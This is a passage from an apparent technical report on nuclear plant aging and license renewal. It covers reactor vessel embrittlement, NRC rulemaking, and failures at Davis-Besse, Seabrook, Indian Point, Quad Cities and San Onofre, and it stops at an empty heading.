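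Owners have a reasonable case for waiting to test a capsule, because a plant has only a few, and one tested at the 40-year fluence can't also provide results for year 80. In its guidance for second renewals, the NRC asks for at least one capsule that covers the added years, but the guidance is not a regulation, and an owner could later change its commitment. Waiting also leaves a long period in which nobody checks the prediction. Rudland and colleagues estimate that an owner who relies on early results could underestimate the shift by as much as 180°F.

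Even a late test might not correct the prediction. To pass the guide's credibility test, a plant's results must lie close to a curve of the standard shape, so high-fluence results that follow a different shape may fail. The owner would then return to the general formula, and the calculation would no longer include the results that showed the problem.

### The NRC's slow response

In March 2022, the staff told the Commission they were highly confident that operating plants were safe and that recent licensing decisions remained valid. They also warned that the formula's error and the missing tests would eventually undermine the case for long-term operation. They asked for permission to write a rule that would require more capsule tests and correct the formula for high-fluence vessels.

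The chairman, Christopher Hanson, voted in favor that October (Hanson, 2022, *Chairman Hanson's Comments on SECY-22-0019*). The Commission gave its approval on July 15, 2025, more than three years after the request. In June 2026 the rule still had no schedule, according to a staff member's presentation (Poehler, 2026, *Reactor Pressure Vessel Embrittlement Rulemaking*). Meanwhile, the NRC kept approving second renewals.

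The Commission also told the staff not to restrict owners to a single formula and to consider letting them adopt alternative methods voluntarily. That same month, it denied a petition for a separate rule on such a method, according to NRC's *Alternative Method for Calculating Embrittlement for Steel Reactor Vessels*. Allowing several formulas could help owners adopt better ones sooner. But unless the rule specifies how to choose among them, an owner could pick whichever gives its vessel the lowest reference temperature.

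The Commission also asked the staff to explore using AI to analyze existing embrittlement data, as a supplement to future samples. An AI model might find patterns that the current formulas miss, but it would be limited by the same shortage of high-fluence results.

### Oconee's limits for 80 years

The three reactors at Oconee in South Carolina show how far ahead owners now project embrittlement. Their pressure-temperature limits are valid for a set number of effective full-power years, which measure operating time as the equivalent time at full power. The first limits for two of the units covered four such years. According to NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, they were based on samples removed after about one year of operation. In 1980 the owner applied to extend the limits to five years. By 2014 they covered 54 years, according to Duke Energy's *Technical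 Specification (TS) Bases Change* (2014).

In October 2025, seven months after Oconee received its second renewal, Duke Energy asked for limits covering 72 effective full-power years, or 80 calendar years. In January 2026, the NRC proposed to find that the change involved no significant hazard (*Applications for Amendments to Facility Operating Licenses*, 2026).

Williams (2025), the NRC's project manager, estimated in the email *Oconee Nuclear Station, Units 1, 2 and 3* that the review of Duke's request would take about 425 staff hours. The agency had taken the median for similar past requests and cut it by 30 percent, even though it considered Duke's approach relatively uncommon and earlier reviews not fully applicable. The target date was September 8, 2026, but the NRC had issued the amendments by June 23, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plants Get Minor Paperwork Tweaks* (2026).

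A fast review can still be a good one, and limits for 72 years may be sound if a vessel's fluence stays in the range where the formula works. But a single approval can now cover the rest of a plant's licensed life, and any later correction depends on someone testing a capsule or revising the formula.

### Samples from retired vessels and used specimens

Retired plants offer a more direct check, because researchers can cut samples from the vessel wall itself. Oak Ridge National Laboratory obtained pieces of the vessel from Zion 1 in Illinois, which closed in 1998. These samples let researchers measure how embrittlement changes through the thickness of the wall. But the reactor had run for the equivalent of only about 15 years at full power, so the samples don't show what happens at high fluence.

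In earlier work on the Gundremmingen A reactor in Germany, researchers compared samples from its retired vessel with stored steel that they had irradiated in a test reactor. The two agreed well when the researchers tested the bars in one direction, but not in the other. They then tested steel from a part of the vessel that had received almost no neutrons and found that it had differed from the stored steel even before irradiation. Radiation had affected both steels about equally, so the disagreement came from the choice of comparison material. Without the extra test, the researchers might have blamed the radiation.

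The main source of new high-fluence data will be steel already broken in earlier tests. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, rebuilt 288 test bars, mostly from used capsule samples, and put them in two operating reactors in 2016 and 2018. After ten more years of exposure, samples of 27 materials should reach the fluences expected in pressurized-water reactors after 80 years, in some cases close to 10²⁰ neutrons per square centimeter. The results should be available after 2028, around the time the oldest US reactors reach 60 years of operation.

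## Inspections and experience from operating plants

Surveillance capsules test only the steel of the reactor vessel. Owners inspect most pipes, bolts, supports and concrete walls directly for damage. Where a calculation assumes 40 years of operation, owners can use these inspections to manage the wear, repairing or replacing the part in time, instead of proving the wear harmless.

Whether inspection works depends largely on timing. Suppose an inspector can detect a crack once it is 2 millimeters deep, the pipe can tolerate a crack of 20 millimeters, and the crack grows by 1 millimeter a year. The owner has 18 years to find it, so an inspection every ten years is enough. If the crack grows by 4 millimeters a year, that window shrinks to four and a half years, and inspections ten years apart will more likely than not miss it. The inspector also has to look in the right place with a method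 that can detect the damage.

### Aging research and the GALL reports

Much of the knowledge behind these inspections came from the aging research program that the NRC began in 1982. *Aging Management Briefing Report* (Chockie and Gregor, 2006) reports that the program ran for about ten years and produced more than 150 technical reports. Researchers studied how batteries, cables, valves, pumps and many other items wear out, and how to detect the decline before they fail. Backup equipment was a particular concern because two identical pumps that have spent decades in the same damp room may both fail in the same accident. One companion program covered the vessel and piping, and another covered concrete structures.

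NRC staff drew on the findings for their catalog of accepted programs, the *Generic Aging Lessons Learned* (GALL) report, and published its first full edition in July 2001. *Using Lessons Learned to Improve the NPP License Renewal Process* (Dozier, Hull and colleagues, 2005) explains that each entry matches a material, its environment and an aging effect with a program. For example, an entry may match loss of metal in carbon steel exposed to leaking reactor water with the program for boric acid corrosion. If a part fits its entry, the NRC does not review the program's adequacy again, so its staff can concentrate on what is unusual about the plant.

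The first edition described parts and conditions so narrowly that owners had to justify trivial differences, so the staff used broader categories in the 2005 edition. Broad categories save work, but they can group parts that age differently. A pipe may match an entry for its material and environment even though its layout puts it under much more stress than similar pipes elsewhere.

A separate catalog, GALL-SLR, covers second renewals. The NRC published it in 2017 and revised it in July 2025.

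### One program and its ten elements

Every GALL program has the same ten elements. The NRC had to change the program for boric acid corrosion after a serious failure. Operators of pressurized-water reactors dissolve boric acid in the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. When this water leaks, it boils away and leaves the acid behind. The dry crystals do little harm, but wet boric acid can quickly eat through carbon steel.

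The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) reproduces the 2001 program in *XI.M10 (NUREG-1801 R0)* and the 2017 version in *XI.M10 (NUREG-2191 R0)*.

| Element | 2001 program | Main changes by 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Carbon and low-alloy steel, and electrical parts, that reactor water could leak onto | Other metals that the acid attacks, and leaks from more systems |
| 2. Preventive actions | Find and repair leaks early; use resistant materials or coatings | Clean up leaks promptly |
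| 3. What staff monitor | White crystals and moisture | Discolored crystals; readings of airborne radioactivity, humidity, temperature and water inventory |
| 4. Detection | Visual inspection | Remove insulation and other obstructions, or justify leaving them |
| 5. Monitoring and trending | Look for crystals during routine walkdowns and maintenance | Keep a list of active leaks and places where they recur |
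| 6. Acceptance criteria | Take corrective action on any leak before further service | Screen every leak; evaluate any that could do harm before further service |
| 7. Corrective actions | Repair the leak and the corroded area; prevent a recurrence | Clean off crystals; check the effects of any enclosure built around a leak |
| 8. Confirmation | Use the plant's quality assurance procedures to check that the repair worked | Little change |
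| 9. Administrative controls | Formal review and approval of procedures | Little change |
| 10. Operating experience | Past leaks; the NRC judged the program effective | Serious corrosion in places that are hard to see; continuing review of new experience |

The 2001 text stated that the visual inspection program "will assure detection of leakage before the loss of the intended function." Eight months after the NRC published the text, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the top of the reactor vessel.

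### Davis-Besse's vessel head

Control rods enter a pressurized-water reactor through nozzles in the vessel's lid, or head. At Davis-Besse, these nozzles were made of a nickel alloy that can crack in hot reactor water. Workers at Bugey 3 in France found the first such crack in 1991. US owners' groups concluded that routine walkdowns would reveal any leak well before boric acid from the coolant had seriously damaged the head, and the NRC agreed in 1993, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*.

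In spring 2001, inspectors at Oconee 3 found cracks running around several nozzles, which could have let a nozzle break off. The NRC asked the owners of the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant's next refueling. The NRC began preparing an order to shut the plant down, but then accepted a shutdown date of February 16, 2002.

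The inspection found cracked nozzles, as the NRC had intended, but workers discovered the hole during the repairs. While they were withdrawing a machine from one nozzle in early March, the nozzle tipped over, which sound steel would have prevented. When they cleared away the boric acid, they found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches that went through more than 6 inches of carbon steel. Only the vessel's stainless steel lining remained, about three-eighths of an inch thick. It had held the full pressure of the reactor, though it was not designed to. A Department of Energy summary, *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, describes the discovery as "by chance."

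Earlier signs included boric acid clogging filters in the radiation monitoring system, coating the fins of the containment's air coolers and building up on the head, according to NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). The plant's staff and the NRC expected the crystals on the head to stay dry. But tests had shown that a leak too small for the plant's instruments to measure could remove about 4 inches of steel a year. At that rate, acid could go through the head in about 20 months, less than the 22 months between Davis-Besse's last two refuelings. Some NRC staff knew of these tests, but most did not.

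The task force therefore doubted that even a well-run program of visual inspections would always find a leak in time. FirstEnergy had not run its program well. In 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC when they argued that the plant could safely keep running. The NRC usually gets a program's results from the owner, so a sound inspection method is not enough if the owner misreports what it finds.

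The NRC then ordered owners of susceptible plants to check the surface of the head and test the nozzles with methods that can find cracks before they leak. In 2010, one of these inspections found cracked nozzles in Davis-Besse's replacement head. The NRC believes that without the inspection, the damage could have progressed to a situation like the one in 2002.

The agency also changed how it uses experience from other plants. It had closed its office for analyzing such experience in 1999, but after Davis-Besse it set up a clearinghouse for reports from US and foreign plants, with a daily meeting to review new events. Even so, foreign reports had little effect on the next edition of GALL. According to Dozier and colleagues, the staff reviewed 33 foreign reports of corrosion and cracking and found that none called for a new entry. Many described problems already in GALL, and a few seemed specific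 to foreign plants. The staff may have been right about those reports, but the Davis-Besse task force had warned that the NRC was too ready to regard foreign experience as irrelevant.

### Seabrook's swelling concrete

At the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, silica in the concrete's stone is reacting with the alkaline cement. The reaction forms a gel between them, and the gel expands as it absorbs water, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Keeping a watching brief* explains. The swelling cracks the concrete. Standard tests done when the plant was built did not predict the reaction. The organization that publishes those tests has since warned that they can miss slow-reacting stone.

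The license renewal review for the Seabrook plant led to the discovery of alkali-silica reaction in its concrete. During the review in 2009, the question arose of how strongly the local groundwater attacks concrete (NRC). The owner, NextEra, took samples from below-ground walls and confirmed the reaction in August 2010, when the plant was about 20 years old. This was the first known case at a US nuclear plant.

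The damage was more extensive than the first small cracks suggested. Over the next several years, NRC inspectors and NextEra found larger cracks, shifted walls, and expansion of the building around the containment. In 2016 the NRC cited NextEra for twice failing to assess promptly whether affected structures could still perform their functions. NextEra made those assessments only after inspectors pressed it.

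NextEra paid for tests on large reinforced specimens at the University of Texas from 2013 to 2016 to find out how much strength the concrete had lost. The reaction did not reduce the specimens' strength within the range tested, because the steel bars resist the swelling, which squeezes the concrete. NextEra now measures expansion through the walls at more than 40 locations. The NRC approved the method in March 2019 and the next day renewed the license to 2050.

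C-10, a local public interest group, had challenged the method, but the hearing took place six months after the renewal. In 2020 a licensing board accepted the method on four conditions. NextEra must:

- check its expansion gauges every six months;
- monitor the steel bars to make sure the swelling does not overstretch them;
- carry out an engineering evaluation wherever expansion is high; and
- examine concrete samples for tiny internal cracks and separated layers.

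The board's changes suggest that the staff's review had left gaps in the monitoring, even though the board agreed with its main conclusion.

ACRS concluded in its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Alkali-Silica Reaction Phenomenon* (2025) that Seabrook's structures still have ample margin and that the reaction is slow enough for NextEra to respond. It also noted that the range of expansion covered by the Texas tests "may potentially be exceeded in the future" and expected NextEra to do more tests. A consultant to C-10 argued that tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology represented the plant better. NRC staff answered that those tests were generic and did not match Seabrook's structures.

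Seabrook has had more ordinary failures despite close attention to its concrete. The NRC's *Seabrook Station* (2026), an inspection report published in November, lists no finding about concrete but reports that corrosion had made holes in the piping of the emergency cooling tower. NextEra knew about the types of corrosion involved but had not completed repairs or preventive maintenance in time. The NRC classed the finding as "self-revealed," meaning the damage became obvious without anyone looking for it, and gave it the lowest rating for safety significance.

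### Broken bolts at Indian Point

The fuel in a pressurized-water reactor sits inside vertical steel plates, which guide the cooling water through the core. At Indian Point 2 in New York, 832 bolts held these plates to a frame. The bolts receive a very high dose of neutrons, which makes stainless steel more likely to crack under stress in hot water. Inspectors in France had been finding cracked bolts since the late 1980s. US owners expected only a small share of the bolts to fail, and the design included many more than were needed to hold the plates in place.

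In March 2016, when Indian Point 2 was nearly 42 years old, its owner, Entergy, tested the bolts with ultrasound, as planned under the aging management program for operation past 40 years. Entergy found that 227 bolts, or 27 percent, were broken, missing or cracked, or could not be tested. Failures tended to cluster because each broken bolt shifts load to the bolts around it. If enough neighboring bolts failed, a plate could come loose and damage the fuel.

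Entergy replaced 278 bolts, including some that had passed the test, and moved the inspection of Indian Point 3 forward from 2019 to 2017. The industry then issued guidance for owners of similar reactors to inspect sooner. The program had worked, since inspectors found the damage before an accident occurred. But the schedule for the first inspection had relied on a badly wrong estimate of how many bolts would fail.

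### Cracked pipes in France

In autumn 2021, during the ten-year inspection of the Civaux 1 reactor, the French operator EDF used ultrasound to look for cracks caused by repeated heating and cooling in the stainless steel pipes that carry emergency cooling water. Inspectors found signals near the welds, and laboratory tests on a section of pipe showed stress corrosion cracking, which occurs when metal is under tension in a corrosive environment. EDF had not been inspecting for this type of cracking because engineers had considered the steel highly resistant to it in the clean, low-oxygen water of a pressurized-water reactor.

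EDF shut down all four reactors of its newest design then in service and began checking the others. By spring 2022, about a dozen were offline because of cracking in their pipes. The newest designs were more affected than the older, simpler ones because their pipes had longer and more complicated layouts, in which layers of hot and cold water formed and stressed the metal. A reactor's age was therefore a poor guide to its risk of cracking.

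EDF used the early results to rank its pipes by risk, but the worst crack was in a pipe it had considered unlikely to crack. EDF reported this crack, at Penly 1, in early 2023. It was 23 millimeters deep in a wall 27 millimeters thick. Workers had repaired the weld twice during construction, which probably left extra stress in the metal. EDF replaced pipes at the 16 most susceptible reactors, improved its ultrasonic method to measure the depth of cracks, and added repaired welds to its inspections.

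### Planned inspections and lucky finds

| Damage | Plant's approximate age | What staff were looking for | How they found the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavity in Davis-Besse's vessel head | 24 years | Cracked nozzles | By chance, during a repair |
| Swelling concrete at Seabrook | 20 years | Effects of groundwater on concrete | Follow-up to the license renewal review |
| Broken bolts at Indian Point 2 | 42 years | Broken bolts | Planned inspection |
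| Cracked pipes at Civaux 1 | 24 years | A different type of crack | Planned inspection |

Indian Point was the only plant where a planned inspection found the kind of damage it was meant to find. At Civaux, the method happened to detect a second kind of crack. At Seabrook, a broad question about the condition of the concrete led to the discovery of a problem nobody had predicted. These cases are a reason to include some open-ended inspections, even where GALL already has an entry.

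Three of the four plants were less than 25 years old. This supports the NRC's 1995 decision to drop the idea of aging "unique to license renewal." It also means passing year 40 without trouble is weak evidence that a plant's owner has identified every kind of damage.

Workers have found other problems partly by chance too. In 2011, contractors at Davis-Besse were cutting an opening in the concrete building around the containment to bring in another new vessel head when they found cracks in the wall. The cracks were unrelated to the type of reaction at Seabrook.

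### What remains uncertain after 60 years

Before the first applications for second renewals, the NRC and the Department of Energy asked panels of experts what might go wrong between years 60 and 80 of operation. In the *Expanded Materials Degradation Assessment*, published in 2014, the experts scored each combination of material and environment for how likely damage was and how well researchers understood it. Damage that was likely but poorly understood became a priority for research.

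Besides embrittlement of the vessel, three subjects stood out. The first was cracking in the stainless steel parts around the core, such as the bolts at Indian Point. The second was concrete, including the reaction at Seabrook and the effect of radiation on concrete near the vessel. Neutrons make some minerals in the stone swell, which can crack the cement around them. The third was electrical cables. Manufacturers test cables with short exposures to intense heat and radiation, and the experts were unsure how well this represents 80 years of slower aging.

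The 2017 edition of GALL-SLR contains programs for all of these subjects. NRC's *Subsequent License Renewal* says the programs focus on long operation and high radiation exposure. The guidance requires owners to assess how radiation affects the strength of concrete once the dose exceeds 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimeter. Concrete around some pressurized-water reactors will probably pass this level before year 80 of operation.

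The NRC says it updates this guidance every five years, but the first revision took eight. NRC's *Technical Bases for Changes in the Subsequent License Renewal Guidance Documents*, published in July 2025, lists the staff's changes. New entries for the vessel, its internal parts and the cooling system fill about ten pages, while those for containments, other structures and electrical parts fill about a page or less each. Changes to the mechanical programs fill more than 60 pages, compared with about four for the structural programs. Page counts are a crude measure, and the guidance on concrete and cables may have needed few corrections. Still, the NRC appears to have learned much more about metal parts since 2017 than about the other subjects on the experts' list.

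For concrete, the clearest result is still the Texas test series for Seabrook, which holds only up to the expansion tested.

### How far experience reaches

Owners and regulators now share experience much more widely than before Davis-Besse. Fourteen countries contribute to an international database on damaged pipes and other passive parts, according to *Review of Operating Experience Involving Material Degradation*. Owners can use such a database to learn about problems that have already appeared at other plants, but it is much less useful for predicting problems at ages that no plant has reached.

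By January 2022, 58 US reactors had operated beyond their original 40 years, although eight of them had since closed, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor License Renewal*. They provide considerable evidence about years 40 to 50, but the evidence quickly becomes sparse after that. Dresden 3 in Illinois, one of the oldest reactors still in service, received its first operating license in January 1971 (NRC), so it has not yet reached 56. Only about ten reactors worldwide are older than 55.

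Calendar age also overstates how much wear these plants have had. A reactor that ran at 60 percent of its maximum output for 20 years and at 90 percent for the next 35 has accumulated about 44 years at full power. A newer reactor that runs at 90 percent throughout reaches the same total in less than 49 years. The newer reactor may therefore have nearly as much radiation damage as the older plants that are supposed to provide advance warning of its problems.

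Some plants have closed because of serious problems, so those still operating are not a random sample of the original fleet. Crystal River 3 in Florida closed after its containment wall cracked during work to replace its steam generators. Owners have closed other plants, such as Yankee Rowe, when they could not resolve doubts about a major part at a reasonable cost. The remaining plants have probably had fewer serious problems, so their record may make long operation look easier than it is.

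The oldest US reactors will reach 60 years of operation in 2029, and Hatch 1 will in 2035. If a new kind of damage appears at 60 years, plants like Hatch may have only about six years to find out whether they have it.

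## Failures found by running changed plants

Experience from older plants helps little when an owner runs a reactor in a condition few others have tried. Two plants suffered damage that nobody's analysis had predicted. At Quad Cities in Illinois, the steam dryers in both reactors broke after an uprate that the NRC had approved. At San Onofre in California, tubes in new steam generators wore out within about a year. NRC rules had let the owner install those generators largely without approval.

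### Broken steam dryers at Quad Cities

In December 2001 the NRC approved a 17.8 percent uprate for Exelon's two boiling-water reactors at Quad Cities, raising each from 2,511 to 2,957 MWt. It was the largest percentage increase in the NRC's table up to that date.

In a steam dryer, wet steam flows between metal vanes, and water droplets hit the vanes and drain back down. The dried steam then flows past the dryer's steel hood and into the steam lines. A damaged dryer lets more droplets through, so staff can detect damage by measuring the moisture in the steam.

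Exelon raised Unit 2's power in March 2002. After nine days of tests, moisture in the steam settled at about 0.03 percent, and in May the staff switched from weekly to monthly samples. In June the moisture rose to 0.30 percent and then 0.74 percent, while the reactor's pressure, water level and steam flow shifted unexpectedly. Exelon reduced power to the old limit but kept the reactor running until July 11. By then, pieces of the steam dryer had entered the steam lines and disturbed the flow readings enough that Exelon could no longer be sure its safety systems would work. The NRC (2003) reconstructed these events in a special inspection after the dryer failed again.

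| Shutdown | Damage | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 2, July 2002 | A quarter-inch cover plate broke up, and pieces entered the steam lines | Half-inch cover plates |
| Unit 2, June 2003 | A crack at least 7 feet long in the hood, broken braces and cracked tie bars | One-inch plates, stiffeners and a device to smooth the flow |
| Unit 1, November 2003 | Cracks in the hood and a missing piece about 6.5 by 9 inches; damage to a relief valve and pipe supports | Repairs to the dryer, valve and supports |

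### Loose pieces from a part with no safety function

A steam dryer does nothing to prevent or limit an accident, so the NRC does not class it as safety equipment, but broken pieces of it can reach equipment that is. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2004) pointed out that at least one fragment had passed both of the valves that seal a steam line in an accident, left the containment and reached the turbine building. A fragment stuck in one of those valves could stop it from closing. NRC inspectors also faulted Exelon for not considering that a loose piece might jam the relief valves, which lower the reactor's pressure in some accidents.

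Exelon never found the missing piece of Unit 1's dryer. Marks on a pump suggested that the piece had passed through it. Exelon concluded that the piece was at the bottom of the reactor vessel and restarted the reactor without retrieving it.

In a notice to all reactor owners, the NRC (2004) judged it very unlikely that loose parts would prevent a safe shutdown. The damaged relief valve at Unit 1 was a more direct concern. The agency noted that a plant may depend more on such valves at higher power, so the uprate could both increase the need for a valve and damage it. It acknowledged that owners and the NRC had reviewed major safety components in detail before uprates but had paid less attention to other equipment and to the smaller parts of safety equipment.

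### How faster steam set up a resonance

Blowing across the top of a bottle produces a note because the air inside vibrates at its own natural frequency. The same thing can happen in a steam line. Relief and safety valves sit at the ends of short branch pipes, and steam rushing past the mouth of a branch breaks into small whirls, or vortices. Faster steam produces more of them per second:

vortex frequency = 0.4 × steam speed ÷ branch diameter

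The factor of 0.4 is typical but depends on the shape of the opening. The steam inside the branch has its own frequency:

branch frequency = speed of sound in steam ÷ (4 × branch length)

When the two frequencies nearly match, each vortex pushes on the steam in the branch at the right moment to strengthen its vibration. Pressure waves then travel along the steam line to the dryer.

Suppose a branch is 0.15 meters wide and 0.8 meters long, and sound travels through the steam at 490 meters per second. The branch frequency is then about 153 cycles per second.

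| Power (invented values) | Steam speed (m/s) | Vortices per second | Ordinary flow load, relative to original power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 50 | 133 | 1.00 |
| 110 percent | 55 | 147 | 1.21 |
| 115 percent | 57.5 | 153 | 1.32 |
| 118 percent | 59 | 157 | 1.39 |

The last column leaves out resonance. The load from ordinary turbulence grows with the square of the steam's speed, so extrapolating from the old power gives an increase of about 39 percent. But near 115 percent power, resonance could multiply the pressure fluctuations many times over. NRC inspectors noted that this kind of resonance has almost no damping, so the vibration can become very large. They also found that small differences in the piping changed the resonance's frequency and strength.

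The dryer's metal can resonate too. With a damping ratio of 1 percent, a plate vibrating at its natural frequency moves about 50 times as far as it would under a steady load of the same size. At 180 cycles per second, it bends more than 15 million times a day, while a plant heats up and cools down a few hundred times in its life.

### Two repairs and two explanations

After the first failure, the reactor's designer, General Electric, concluded that a vibration of around 180 cycles per second had matched the natural frequency of the cover plate. Exelon installed a plate twice as thick, which had a higher natural frequency, and the new plate held. But General Electric had analyzed only the area around the break, without modeling the whole dryer or examining in detail whether this or another vibration could damage other parts.

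Unit 2 then ran for about nine months with normal moisture levels. On May 1, 2003, the measured moisture jumped from 0.05 to 0.317 percent. Chemists blamed radioactive antimony that had entered the sample after an unplanned shutdown in April, and expected the readings to fall. The next day's reading was 0.16 percent, still three times the earlier level, and the moisture then rose slowly. Exelon shut the reactor down on May 8 to repair relief valves but restarted it two days later without inspecting the dryer. It decided to reduce power if the moisture exceeded 0.35 percent.

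Engineers at the plant argued that large pieces were unlikely to break off because the cover plate was now stronger. Exelon's corporate engineers thought a new kind of failure might be under way, which would make loose pieces more likely as the damage progressed. NRC inspectors found that the two groups had not explored this disagreement before approving continued operation.

The moisture passed the limit on May 28, and the June inspection revealed a long crack in the hood, on the same side as the first failure but outside the repaired area. General Electric's new analysis pointed to slower pressure fluctuations, below 50 cycles per second, which could have matched the hood's natural frequency of 24. The second repair raised that frequency to 67 and reduced the calculated stress from 33,400 to 9,200 pounds per square inch, low enough that the steel should not crack no matter how many times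 it bends.

The inspectors accepted the repair for at least the rest of the fuel cycle. They also noted that nobody had established the cause of the slow fluctuations, and that the evidence for them came from instruments at other plants. Exelon had considered features specific to Unit 2, including its relief valves, but could not explain why only that reactor had failed. Less than three months after the inspection report, Unit 1 showed the same symptoms.

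According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, Exelon blamed the failures on "a lack of industry experience and knowledge" about vibration in dryers. The group argued that Exelon was in effect running an experiment to fill that gap, which is a fair description of operating a dryer under new loads without instruments on it. An engineer at the Electric Power Research Institute said in an interview in Nuclear Engineering International's *Upgrading & Uprating* (2010) that dryer problems are not always connected with uprates. Some dryers had cracked early in their plants' lives, at the original power.

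Nobody had been required to inspect Unit 2's dryer in the years before the uprate, so the NRC could not tell whether it already had cracks. Still, three failures in two reactors within two years of the approval are hard to explain without the uprate.

### Measuring the load

Exelon replaced both dryers in 2005. Its slides for *Steam Dryer Design Technical Meeting* (2005) included plans for instruments on the new dryer and tests during startup. The company also put strain gauges on the steam lines. A passing pressure wave stretches the pipe very slightly, and the gauges measure the stretching. Engineers can then estimate the load on the dryer using a model of how sound travels through the steam lines. Exelon described this method and tests on a scale model in *Quad Cities Replacement Steam Dryer Meeting* (2005).

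Measurements from Unit 2 confirmed that vortices were causing resonance in the branches leading to the relief and safety valves, according to *Quad Cities Unit 2 Main Steam Line Acoustic Source Identification*. Exelon later modified the branches to change their natural frequency, which reduced the vibration at its source. Earlier repairs had strengthened whichever part had just broken.

*Quad Cities Unit 1 Replacement Steam Dryer Stress and Fatigue Analysis* (Wellstein, Pinsker and colleagues, 2005) used measured conditions to calculate the stresses in the other new dryer at full uprated power. Engineers still had to calculate the stresses because a gauge on a steam line cannot measure them in every weld of the dryer, but they could now base the calculation on a load measured at the plant.

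### Raising power in steps at Vermont Yankee

Vermont Yankee was the first boiling-water reactor to receive an extended uprate after the Quad Cities failures. Its license amendment required Entergy to pause three times while raising the reactor to full power.

| Hold point (percent of original power) | Reactor power (MWt) |
|---|---|
| 105 | 1,673 |
| 110 | 1,752 |
| 115 | 1,832 |
| 120 (full uprate) | 1,912 |

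At each of the first three levels, Entergy had to hold power steady for 24 hours, collect data, inspect the plant and send the NRC an evaluation of the dryer. It could not raise power again until 96 hours after the NRC confirmed receipt. While raising power between levels, it had to read 32 strain gauges on the steam lines every hour.

The main criterion was a limit curve, which gave the largest acceptable pressure fluctuation at each frequency. If any reading exceeded the curve, Entergy had to return to a power level where all readings were acceptable, and could not raise power again until it had shown that the dryer would hold. A reading reached its limit during the ascent, and Entergy paused to redo the analysis. The plant reached full power in May 2006.

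Strain gauges can detect a dangerous load within hours, before it has done much damage. Moisture samples could not do this at Quad Cities in 2002, because the dryer worked normally during the nine days of testing and failed about three months later. But the limit curve depends on the model that converts steam line readings into dryer stresses, and the ACRS had criticized the methods behind Vermont Yankee's dryer analysis.

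Scale models have a similar weakness. NRC inspectors warned that the first tests for Quad Cities had used only a square hood, so the results might not apply to dryers with stepped or curved hoods. An owner therefore needs a model of its own plant and measurements from that plant to check the model.

The NRC's 2007 revision of its vibration guidance made clear that the staff's reviews should cover steam generators too, according to *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015). But the revision was vague about how thorough those reviews should be.

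### New steam generators at San Onofre

Southern California Edison was already having new steam generators built for its two pressurized-water reactors at San Onofre. In each generator, hot reactor water flows through thousands of thin tubes, each bent into an upside-down U, and boils a separate supply of water around them. The tube walls are part of the barrier that contains the reactor water. The steam leaves the containment building, so a broken tube can let radioactive material escape.

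In 2004, Edison chose Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build the generators. Audits over the following months found weaknesses in how Mitsubishi controlled its designs, and Edison required extra oversight until May 2006. The new tubes used an alloy that resists corrosion better than the old one but conducts heat less well, so the generators needed at least 10 percent more tube surface to deliver the same power. The designers fitted more tubes, 9,727 in each generator, by packing them closer together and removing a central support.

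Edison concluded that 10 CFR 50.59 allowed it to make the replacement without prior approval, except for related changes to its technical specifications. NRC inspectors reviewed this evaluation and found no problem. Unit 2 returned to service in April 2010 and Unit 3 in February 2011.

On January 31, 2012, an alarm at Unit 3 indicated that reactor water was leaking into a steam generator. Operators shut the reactor down quickly, and the estimated radiation dose to a member of the public was less than a millionth of the annual limit. Inspections showed that more than 100 tubes had worn against each other, and eight failed pressure tests. Unit 2, which was already shut down for refueling, had two tubes with similar wear. The new generators had run for the equivalent of about one year at full power in Unit 3 and 1.7 years in Unit 2, according to NRC's *SONGS Steam Generator Tube Degradation*.

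### The vibration that the design codes missed

When fluid flows across a bundle of tubes, the movement of one tube changes the flow around its neighbors and pushes them. At low speeds, the movement dies out. Above a critical speed, each swing draws more energy from the flow, and the tubes soon strike one another. Engineers call this fluid-elastic instability, and they estimate the critical speed with Connors' equation:

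critical speed = K × f × d × √(2πζm ÷ ρd²)

- K is a constant that engineers determine from tests.
- f is the tube's natural frequency and d is its diameter.
- ζ is the damping ratio, which describes how quickly the tube stops vibrating.
- m is the tube's mass per unit of length and ρ is the density of the fluid.

The stability ratio is the actual flow speed divided by the critical speed, at which the tubes become unstable, so it must stay below 1. Mitsubishi calculated ratios of 0.5 or less, so the flow could apparently have been at least twice as fast before the tubes became unstable.

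The speeds in that calculation were wrong. In *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012), an NRC inspection team compared the codes. For one tube, Mitsubishi's design code gave a peak speed of 2.5 meters per second, while a different code gave 5.6 when Mitsubishi ran it and 5.2 when the NRC did. An error that large would by itself eliminate the apparent factor-of-two margin. The design code also predicted too little steam around the tubes, and steam damps a tube's movement less than water does.

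Mitsubishi had evidence for its code in a 2002 report, which found that both codes agreed well with data from a French test facility. The NRC team was not convinced that this comparison was an adequate check, and Mitsubishi did not test a mockup specific to San Onofre's design.

The whole industry's design practice also had a gap. Flat bars between the tubes kept them from swinging sideways, out of the plane of the U. Designers assumed that the bars would also prevent instability within the plane, where the tubes are stiffer. At San Onofre the tubes became unstable in that direction, which Dapas and colleagues call the first known case in any nuclear steam generator. If the design code had given the right speeds, the high stability ratio might have alerted Mitsubishi to a problem, but standard practice would not have led its engineers to check for in-plane instability.

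Even the better code could not account for Unit 3 having much more damage than Unit 2 after only about half the operating time, since the two units had essentially the same design and the same flow. Mitsubishi's studies suggested that the bars pressed more firmly against the tubes in Unit 2, probably because of small differences in manufacturing. Pressure tests and inspections before installation had not revealed this either, because they did not reproduce the flow of steam past the tubes.

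In October 2012 Edison proposed to run Unit 2 at no more than 70 percent power for up to 150 days and then inspect the tubes again. In May 2013 an NRC licensing board ruled that the agency's process for approving the restart amounted to a license amendment. Edison announced on June 7 that it would close both reactors for good, and the Commission later vacated the ruling as moot.

### Would prior review have caught the flaw?

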